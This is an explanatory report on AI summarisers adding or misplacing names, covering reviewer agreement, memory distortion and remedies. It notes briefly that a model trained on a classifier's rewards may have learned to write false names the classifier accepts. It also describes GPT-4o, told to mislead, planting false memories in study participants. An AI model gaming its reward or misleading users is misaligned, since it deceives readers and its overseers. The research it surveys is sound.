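Suppose two reviewers each label 90 of 100 names as supported and 10 as added. By chance alone they would agree on about 82 names (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 91, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When errors are rare, reviewers often agree by chance, so 91% agreement is much weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

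Cao and colleagues measured high agreement on names, dates and numbers, with a kappa of 0.81 on a sample of 800 items. On average, 93.1% of the annotators chose the majority's label for an item. In the 2020 study, annotators had to mark the unsupported words themselves, and their kappas ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, depending on who or what had written the summaries. For judging whether a summary was true, the kappas ranged from 0.88 to 0.91. Agreement was probably lower on marking words partly because annotators had to choose exactly the same words, while judging truth required one verdict on a whole sentence.

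Durmus and colleagues hired crowd workers and found much less agreement. In a pilot, the workers could not agree on whether incoherent sentences, such as one in which Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3, were faithful, so the researchers added a first step to remove sentences that made no sense. For the remaining summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, 76% to 77% of workers sided with the majority for three of the four models, and 95% for the fourth. On XSum, where summaries reword the article much more, only 70% to 72% did. The researchers concluded that people find it harder to catch unfaithful content when a summary departs further from the wording of its source.

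The XSum result is even weaker than it looks. If five people answer a yes-or-no question at random, on average about 69% of them will be in the majority. Five workers judged each sentence in the step that removed nonsense, and if five also judged faithfulness, their agreement on XSum was barely better than chance. Cao's 93.1% comes from summaries of the same collection, but those annotators were researchers and graduate students, and they judged one name at a time.

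Specialists can disagree badly too. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, label the summaries in FaithBench. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa. When the annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. They then discussed their differences, though nobody had to change their answer. After the discussion, alpha was 0.75 for clearly sound and clearly faulty summaries, and 0.58 when doubtful cases had their own category. FaithBench's summaries are unusually difficult, but these final figures were measured after discussion, so a single reviewer working alone would probably be less reliable.

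### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Reviewers can agree closely because they all miss the same errors. Subbiah and colleagues showed this in a study of 96 summaries, which GPT and Claude models of the time wrote from 32 amateur short stories on Reddit. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, approved 97% of the summaries by majority vote, while four freelancers from Upwork approved 64% and the researchers approved 45%.

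They then had three groups review the summaries. Three freelancers judged the summaries sentence by sentence and explained each error. Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Three other freelancers judged whole summaries after reading a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. The researchers merged the results into a final list of 60 faulty summaries. The table is calculated from their published figures.

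| Reviewers | Faulty summaries found (of 60) | Sound summaries wrongly flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers, with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros occur because the final list accepted every error that those two groups reported. The researchers checked only the third group's errors before adding them. There may also be errors that nobody found.

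The freelancers in the first row had a kappa of 0.85, which many studies would treat as proof of reliable labels. The three researchers had a kappa of only 0.27 and all gave the same first verdict on just 46% of the summaries, yet they found eight more faulty summaries than the freelancers did. Part of the difference in kappa comes from judging whole summaries instead of single sentences, but a high kappa was still a poor guide to how many errors a group had found.

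No group found every faulty summary. The first group alone caught two, the researchers alone caught four, and the freelancers with suggestions alone caught six. One error that only the researchers noticed involved a name. The summary described "a small terrier named Tomorrow", but in the story a girl tells the dog "I'll see you tomorrow" and he mistakes the word for his name. One error that only the freelancers with suggestions found was about who had said what. In the story, a man rejects the main character and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both to the same man.

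Both are closer to misplaced names than to added ones, and a search for names would have missed them. Many of the other errors depended on how a reader interprets the story. An added name is easier to check, because a reviewer can search the source for it. The freelancers' 58% success rate therefore probably understates how often reviewers would catch added names, at least if they check every name.

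The first group's labels also suggest that errors become harder to see as models improve. Subbiah and colleagues called a faulty summary easy if all three freelancers marked the same sentence, and hard if one of them missed it. The three older models produced nine easy cases and six hard ones, while the three newer models produced five easy and 15 hard. But the numbers are small, and the two sets of models summarised different stories.

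Missed errors can also distort tests of automatic detectors. One detector used ChatGPT to split each summary into claims and GPT-4 to check them. Its balanced accuracy was 67% when scored against the freelancers' labels, almost the same as the researchers' 69%, so anyone who had only those labels might have concluded that the detector was as good as an expert. The detector scored 65% against the final list and the researchers scored 86%, though the researchers had an advantage because that list included their own findings.

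### Is a true added name an error?

Reviewers can agree on every fact and still label a summary differently. In one summary, an article's "Mr Juncker" became European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added first name and title are correct, but reviewers may disagree on whether adding them is an error.

Cao and colleagues do not think adding Juncker's title is an error. They argue that many true additions help readers, as the title helps someone who doesn't know who Juncker is. Maynez and colleagues also accept true additions that improve the summary, though they acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus. They point out that people naturally use background knowledge when they summarise. A good sports report depends on understanding the game, and a summary for a particular audience should take account of what that audience knows. In their example about the London mayoral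 election, the article did not give the year, but the journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly supplied 2016.

The opposing rule judges a summary against its source alone. HALoGEN and Vectara's leaderboard both use this rule. The main argument for it is that readers take a summary as an account of what a document contains. If a witness statement mentions only "Mr Shah", a summary that adds a first name, even a correct one, implies that the witness identified a particular person.

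The stricter rule is also more practical, because a reviewer needs only the source. Under the looser rule, someone has to look up each addition, since so many of the additions in both studies were false. The search may find nothing, in which case Cao's annotators labelled the name false. That is reasonable for national news but less so for a village councillor or a company's internal report.

The choice should probably depend on what the summary is for. In a news digest, adding "Jean-Claude" saves the reader a search and is unlikely to harm anyone. The source-only rule seems clearly better for minutes, medical notes and police reports, because they record what someone said or did and people may later rely on their exact contents.

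Bao and colleagues tried to avoid a simple choice between the two rules by giving annotators four labels. One is "benign", for unsupported content that a reader would accept. The others are "consistent" if the source supports a passage, "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" if it is a clear error. The labels for the Leeds post might be:

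| Summary of the Leeds post | Source-only rule | Rule that allows true additions | FaithBench label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds City Council in West Yorkshire delays bus-lane scheme | error | acceptable | benign |
| Council delays bus-lane scheme after complaint that Leeds residents were not consulted | depends on the reviewer | acceptable if true | questionable |
| Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme after Councillor Joan Pell objects | error | error | unwanted |

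The second summary is doubtful because the post doesn't specify where the "residents" live. Most people would assume Leeds, but the scheme could also affect a neighbouring town.

A summary with several kinds of problem gets the label for the worst one. A summary that mentioned both West Yorkshire and Joan Pell would count as unwanted because of Joan Pell, even though the county is harmless.

Counting acceptable additions as errors can change which model looks better. Among FaithBench's difficult summaries, 49.2% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained something unwanted, compared with 63.9% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. If questionable and benign content also counts, the rates are 83.6% for Claude and 78.7% for Phi, because Claude added more material that the annotators found acceptable.

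The drawback of the extra labels is that annotators agreed least on "benign" and "questionable". An organisation could avoid much of this disagreement by asking reviewers to record, for every added name, that the source does not mention it and whether it is correct. Editors could then apply whichever rule suits the document without repeating the review.

### Checking a summary from memory

Some reviewers have no source text to consult. Someone who attended a meeting may approve an AI summary of it by comparing it with what they remember. An experiment in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) suggests that this is a bad way to find errors.

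SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study in which participants watched a 25-second animated clip of a red car approaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. One or two days later, participants read an AI-written summary of the clip and answered 12 two-choice questions. The researchers had edited some of the summaries to mention the wrong sign.

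The results cover 328 people who passed the attention checks. Those who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one, who did worse than guessing. Participants correctly answered whether it was day or night in the clip 96.6% of the time, so they had not simply forgotten it.

*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that the effect was the same whether the researchers told participants that an AI model or a person had written the summary. It also reports that people who trusted AI less or knew more about it were no more resistant.

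The experiment doesn't establish that the summary erased the original memory. Some participants may never have noticed the sign and believed what they read. The accurate summaries presumably repeated the right answer, so the 83.6% figure doesn't measure unaided memory. Whether the summary supplied or changed a reviewer's memory, comparing the summary with that memory will not reveal the error.

The wrong sign is more like Joan Pell than Arsenal, because a yield sign is plausible at a junction. Sim, Eiger and Kohno did not test people's names or anything unrelated to the subject. Someone who attended the council meeting would probably remember that no football club voted, but they might be much less sure which councillor objected, particularly if they did not know the councillors personally.

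Timing may make this worse. SmarterArticles also recounts a 1978 series of experiments by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident. Misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than right after the slides. A person who opens an AI summary a week after a meeting and immediately approves it is in much the same position as those who were misled just before the test. That person could check the summary against notes taken during the meeting or, better still, a recording.

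In a related experiment, described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, some read a summary by GPT-4o and others discussed the article with it. In both cases the model was either honest or deliberately misleading. A control group did neither. Each of the five groups had 36 people. MIT Media Lab, in an overview of its research on false memories, reports that misleading chatbot conversations caused significantly more false recollections than misleading text did. The chatbots were told to mislead, so the result does not give a rate for ordinary mistakes, but it is still a reason for reviewers to open the source instead of asking the chatbot whether its summary is right.

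### Do model-written critiques help reviewers?

A model can also help by pointing out possible errors for a person to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested this by having people criticise summaries with and without a model-written list of problems. With the list, they found more problems at every level of severity and took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down.

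Criticisms of accuracy, which would include an added name, rose only modestly. The largest increases were in minor problems and in criticisms of what a summary had left out. The researchers had also trained the critique model on work by the same group of reviewers, so it may have suited them better than it would suit other people.

Reviewers reworded only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used. The criticisms may have been good, or the reviewers may have accepted them too easily. The experiment by Subbiah and colleagues gives some support to both explanations. Freelancers given GPT-4's suggestions found the largest number of faulty summaries, but they also rejected many sound ones.

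In one of those cases, Margaret Scott curses the father of the main character, Hope, and Hope suffers from the curse too. The summary called Hope a victim of the curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was inconsistent with the story, and the freelancers agreed because the curse was technically aimed at the father. GPT-4's two other suggestions for that summary were also wrong.

Experts may be open to the same influence. When Atasoy and colleagues re-examined disputed labels in 2026, they had already read the explanations from the two model judges, and they usually sided with the models when both agreed. The models may well have been right, but the check would have been fairer if the researchers had judged the labels before reading the explanations.

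Subbiah and colleagues recommend using model suggestions when it is important to miss as few errors as possible, then doing a second review to remove false alarms. This review should be easier for added names than for most errors. To judge a suggestion that Hope is not really a victim, a reviewer has to interpret the story and can be persuaded by a confident explanation. But a reviewer can search the Leeds post in a few seconds to check a suggestion that it never mentions Joan Pell.

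## What reduces added names, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce added names while training a model, while it writes a summary, or after the summary is finished. On XSum, the collection of BBC articles, the main remedies from 2021 to 2023 all made added names rarer, but none eliminated them. Most also made the summaries less similar to the human-written ones, partly because those contain added names too. Tests on current models mostly cover prompts and reasoning, and the improvements are small.

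### Training a model to prefer supported names

Removing training pairs with unsupported names reduces added names, but it throws away data. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) kept every pair and labelled it instead. They calculated precision-source for each human summary, sorted the pairs into three groups of about equal size, and put a special token for "low", "medium" or "high" in front of each article. The model learned what summaries in each group look like. For a new article, the software always supplies the "high" token.

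Suppose a reference summary names Leeds but its article mentions only "the council". That pair would probably have the "low" token, so the model would learn to associate guessing a city with "low" rather than "high".

On XSum, the method raised the share of names in the summaries that also appear in the article from 54.1% to 59.4%. (Nan's 93.6% for a similar model came from a looser matching rule and a filtered set of test articles.) Expert annotators read 50 of the summaries and found that the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 54% to 41%, while the share that were entirely faithful rose from 15% to 28%. The summaries contained about as many names as before, so the model had not improved just by leaving names out.

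Entity coverage control treats all unsupported names alike. Cao and colleagues penalised only the false ones, using their classifier to label the names in the training summaries. Each token of a summary received a reward:

R(token) is −r if the token belongs to a name that the classifier labels false. Otherwise, it is the probability that an ordinary summariser gives the token.

During this training, the model learned from the journalists' summaries rather than from summaries it wrote itself. Each token was weighted by the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the summary, so a false name also lowered the weight of the words before it.

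With r set to 4, the share of names missing from the article fell from 42.0% to 32.8%. As intended, the share of names that the classifier labeled true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%, while true additions stayed at roughly a fifth of all names. But the same classifier produced both the rewards and these last two scores. It had missed 44% of the false names in an earlier test, so the model may partly have learned to write false names that the classifier labels true. The summaries' score from a separate program that checks the relations between words also rose, from 34.6 to 40.8.

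Newer training methods also use rewards. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* rewards small reasoning models for each step that the supplied text supports. Rewarding only the final answer made their reasoning less faithful, even when the answer was correct. The tests used questions about a text, not summaries, and did not include large models. *TrueBrief* (2026), which covers small summarisers, includes a prompt for a model to replace each item in a list with "a close but different value". This would produce plausible errors, like Joan Pell in the Leeds example, instead of obvious ones like Arsenal.

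### Planning the names first

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to list the names, dates and numbers it would use before it wrote a summary. This gives a program the chance to intervene:

1. The model reads the article and writes its list.
2. The program deletes every item, or part of an item, that is not in the article.
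3. The model writes the summary from the article and the shortened list.

For the Leeds post, the list "Leeds United, Amina Shah" would become "Leeds, Amina Shah".

On XSum test articles where the journalist's summary used only names from the article, deletion raised the share of the model's names found in the article from 75.1% to 94.3%. Where the journalist had added names, the share rose from 35.7% to 74.6%. Some added names remained because nothing forces the model to keep to the list. Planning without deletion did not help because the model included the added names in its plan.

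Human raters noticed less of a difference. On the harder set, their average faithfulness score rose from 3.31 to 3.53 out of 5, and to 3.85 when the researchers also filtered the training data. On the easier set, the differences between systems were not statistically significant.

Deletion can remove a false name, but it can also remove correct details and may not stop the model from inventing others. In one example, the football club Walsall had signed a defender, Luke Leahy, from Falkirk on a two-year contract. The model's list of details to include had "Liam Leahy" and "two" years. The program deleted the false first name and the correct contract length, and the new summary had "Leahy" joining "on a free transfer". A version of the model trained on filtered data received the same shortened list and wrote "for an undisclosed fee". A free transfer has no fee, so at least one summary was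 wrong about the terms.

### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which needs no extra training. At each step, the software runs the model twice, once with the source and once without it, and favours words that the source makes more likely. If s is the source, x is the request together with the words already written, and w is a possible next word, the adjusted probability is

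P̃(w) ∝ P(w | s, x) × [P(w | s, x) / P(w | x)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength α is 0 for ordinary writing, and Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries.

Suppose the model has written "Leeds" and the post only weakly influences the next word. The table uses the same invented probabilities as the earlier example where an association outweighed the source, and it counts all other words as a single option.

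| Next word | Without the post | With the post | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| United | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Any other word | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Including the post makes "United" less likely and "City" more likely, but "United" is still the most likely word. The adjustment exaggerates both changes, so "City" becomes slightly more likely than "United" at α = 0.5 and clearly more likely at α = 1.

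In one of the paper's examples, an article about an Irish actor's death referred to him as Lally. Ordinary decoding produced a summary that called him "Pat Lally", a "Westminister actor", and gave his age as 82. With the adjustment, the summary called him "Actor Lally" and named two series from the article.

All eight models the researchers tested scored higher on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. On XSum, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 47.7 to 66.4. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-trained family tested, gained less, and its larger version rose from 29.8 to 35.0. Today's assistants are also instruction-trained, so they might gain less too. The researchers did not count names separately.

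The method can also introduce a wrong name. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died and supplied a text that named Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding gave the right answer, but context-aware decoding changed it to Richard Harris, the first actor. The formula may explain why. If the model was already sure of Gambon without the text, the text could hardly make his name more likely. But the text's mention of the first actor might have raised the probability of Harris from, say, 0.0005 to 0.03, a sixtyfold increase. At α = 1, that would be enough for Harris to overtake Gambon.

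For each word, their own method usually chooses one of the two ordinary predictions. In their question-answering tests, it used a combined prediction for only 1% to 2% of tokens. It also had the best automatic faithfulness score on dialogue summaries.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six open models on questions about a supplied passage. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, but lowered them by 2.1 points when the two agreed. That loss matters because most documents people want summarised probably don't contradict what a model has learned. The researchers' alternative makes one comparison with an unrelated passage and another with an instruction to ignore the passage. It raised scores by 7.2 points when the passage contradicted what the model had learned and by 0.8 points when they agreed,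 but it needs three runs of the model per token instead of two.

None of these methods works with a model whose owner hides its token probabilities, so Tao and Agrawal could not apply them to GPT-5.2. Apple could use them for notifications, because it controls the model on the phone, but the extra runs would take time and battery power.

### Choosing the candidate with the fewest risky names

A developer can also have a model write many summaries and keep one with the smallest share of added names. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, generated 77 candidates for each article by varying how the software picked each token. They scored each candidate by the percentage of its names, including quantities, that were not in the article (100% minus precision-source). From the candidates with the lowest score, they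 chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

Three annotators examined summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles to check whether a name that doesn't appear in the article is a good warning sign of hallucination. They judged 71% of these names to be hallucinations and 29% to be inferable from the article, as when an article mentions New York and the summary mentions the United States.

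The 71% comes from a small sample of roughly 59 names. The annotators examined 145 names with no exact match in the article, but based on the published percentages, about 86 were just different forms of a name that did appear there. Of the rest, about 17 were inferable and about 42 were hallucinations. The 71% may also include correct names, because the annotators counted even a correct name as a hallucination if confirming it took outside knowledge.

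Choosing by risk cut the share of summaries containing a name that isn't in the article from 3.86% to 0.035% on CNN/DailyMail, and from 52.5% to 21.5% on XSum.

More candidates are not always enough, as the remaining 21.5% shows. If 95% of candidates for an article contained an added name and the errors were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that all 77 did. The model must therefore have added a name almost every time for many XSum articles. Two annotators checked the names in ten XSum summaries and found that 61.7% were correct, compared with 48.7% for the standard method. They often disagreed before discussing their labels, so this comparison is weak evidence.

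### Correcting the finished summary

The simplest correction is to replace an added name with one of the same type from the source. This works for the Leeds post, where the only organisation is Leeds City Council and the only person is Amina Shah. But a longer article might name six councillors, and the program could easily choose the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with one of this kind. In their human evaluation, the latter reduced the share of summaries with extrinsic hallucinations from 54% to 48% but increased the share with intrinsic ones from 39% to 57%. It had replaced some added names with names that are in the source but used in the wrong place, which a search for names missing from the source cannot detect.

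Current methods usually have a language model rewrite the faulty part. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) has a model extract a summary's main claims, with attention to names, and checks them against the source and other evidence. The method edits a claim only if the evidence contradicts it strongly enough, and tries to leave the rest of the summary unchanged. This should correct "Leeds United delays bus-lane scheme", but Joan Pell's supposed objection might remain because nothing in the post contradicts it.

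### Prompts and reasoning in current models

Most users can change only the prompt. Liu and colleagues had human raters compare human summaries with ones that models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote from different prompts. Lower percentages in the table mean the models did better.

| Instructions to the model | Human summary rated more faithful |
|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a summary | 74% |
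| Detailed instructions | 68% |
| Detailed instructions, listing the main claims and evidence first | 65% |
| Detailed instructions, then checking and revising a draft | 64% |

The detailed instructions for four of the five collections told the model not to add information. These instructions seem to have helped more than either extra step, but each condition used only 120 documents, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the result by only one point, which is consistent with many of these errors having a more persistent cause than random sampling.

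Reasoning has mixed effects on faithfulness. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tried eight prompting strategies with GPT-4.1 and compared them with the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the best average faithfulness scores, but when they told it to reason for longer, its scores fell on all three collections they checked. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no consistent pattern.

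One strategy generated several summaries and used a model judge to choose the best. Akani and colleagues' method is similar but uses a count of names instead of a judge. The judge-based strategy did well on similarity to human summaries but not on faithfulness. A judge that also rewards coverage and fluency may choose an informative summary with an added name over a plainer one without it.

In another strategy, GPT-4.1 first copied out the most important sentences from the source and then used them to write a summary. Human raters gave these summaries 3.98 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.42 for GPT-5's summaries. Because the summaries came from different models, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying sentences first. The GPT-4.1 summaries scored only 2.77 for completeness. In one case, the copied sentences left out the last step of instructions for cutting vegetables,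 so the summary did too.

Of the older remedies, context-aware decoding has most clearly led to newer methods. Choosing among candidates, revising drafts and rewarding faithfulness are also still used, usually with a language model doing the checking. There seem to be no published tests of entity coverage control or name planning on the latest assistants. Both require retraining the model, which most people who use an assistant through a company's website can't do.

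### What the remedies cost

The table compares the older remedies on XSum. The starting figures differ because the studies used different models and matching rules. The name planning figures cover only the harder set of articles.

| Remedy | Names found in the article | ROUGE-1 | Extra work for each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity coverage control | 54.1% → 59.4% | 44.8 → 43.8 | almost none |
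| Penalty for false names | 58.0% → 67.2% | 45.1 → 43.0 | none |
| Name planning with deletion | 35.7% → 74.6% | 49.0 → 44.9 | a list and a second draft |
| Choosing by the risk of names | 72.3% → 93.1% | 45.3 → 40.2 | 77 candidates |

ROUGE-1, the word-overlap score, fell in every row. Some of that loss is misleading, because a model loses points for leaving out a name that is in the journalist's summary but not in the article. With name planning, ROUGE-1 fell by about four points on the harder articles, but human ratings of overall quality rose from 2.81 to 3.13 out of 5.

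The five-point drop in the last row came mainly from using randomly varied candidates instead of the standard search for a probable summary. When Akani and colleagues ignored names and chose the most probable of the 77 candidates, ROUGE-1 was 40.3, almost the same as with their method.

Losing useful background is a more serious drawback. A strict method could not add "Jean-Claude" where the article has only "Mr Juncker", whereas Cao's reward is designed to keep such additions.

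A model can also avoid added names by copying too much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 92.6% of the names in summaries from a BART model with no training in summarisation appeared in the article. This was the highest share of any system they tested on XSum, so the model would have ranked first on precision-source. But it mostly copied from the article, and its ROUGE-1 score was only 19.5.

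Misplaced names remain with any of these remedies unless a later check catches them. Deleting unsupported names from a plan leaves every name from the source available for the wrong role. Context-aware decoding could make such errors more likely. Suppose a summary of the Leeds post begins "Bus-lane scheme delayed by", and with the post as context, "Leeds" is eight times as likely as "Amina" to come next. The formula boosts "Amina" more because it is much less likely without the post. If the probabilities without the post were 0.01 for "Leeds" and 0.0001 for "Amina", adjusting with α = 0.5 would leave "Leeds" only about twice as likely.

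Shen, Liang and Xuan (2023), in *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*, treated misplaced names as a separate problem. In one of their examples, an article said the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights had counted 310,000 deaths in the civil war, while the UN estimated at least 220,000. The summary attributed the 310,000 figure to the UN. Their training method teaches a model to link each name with the sentences about it by comparing those sentences with ones about other names. Human evaluators found noticeably fewer misplaced names, and ROUGE scores hardly changed. The method targets only names that are already in the source, so a developer would need another method for added names such as Arsenal.

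### When to quote the headline instead

For a single news alert, quoting the headline is usually better than summarising it. The headline is already short, and its writer had access to the whole article. Apple's model had only the text of the alerts, so rewording them had little benefit and could easily introduce errors. Shortening the headline about Keir Starmer and the supermarket saved only a few words but reversed his position.

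An exact copy of the headline cannot add a name or change anyone's role, but the software has to copy it directly, because a model asked to quote the headline can still change the words. Apple uses labels and italics to warn readers that a summary may be wrong, but these don't make the summary more accurate.

Quoting the headline also has drawbacks, since it may be vague. The headline of the BBC's story about João Lucas Reis da Silva, for example, did not name him. Readers would have had to open the article to learn who he was, but they would not have been told that he was Rafael Nadal. A headline can also be wrong, or become misleading if the phone cuts it off.

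The main argument for summarising a bundle of alerts is that it saves space. Five headlines may not fit on a lock screen, but the phone could show the newest one in full and the number of others. Summaries are more useful for long reports, meetings and email threads, which often have no headline that covers the important points. Even for these, a program can show the source sentence containing each name beside the summary, so readers can check who did what without searching the whole document.
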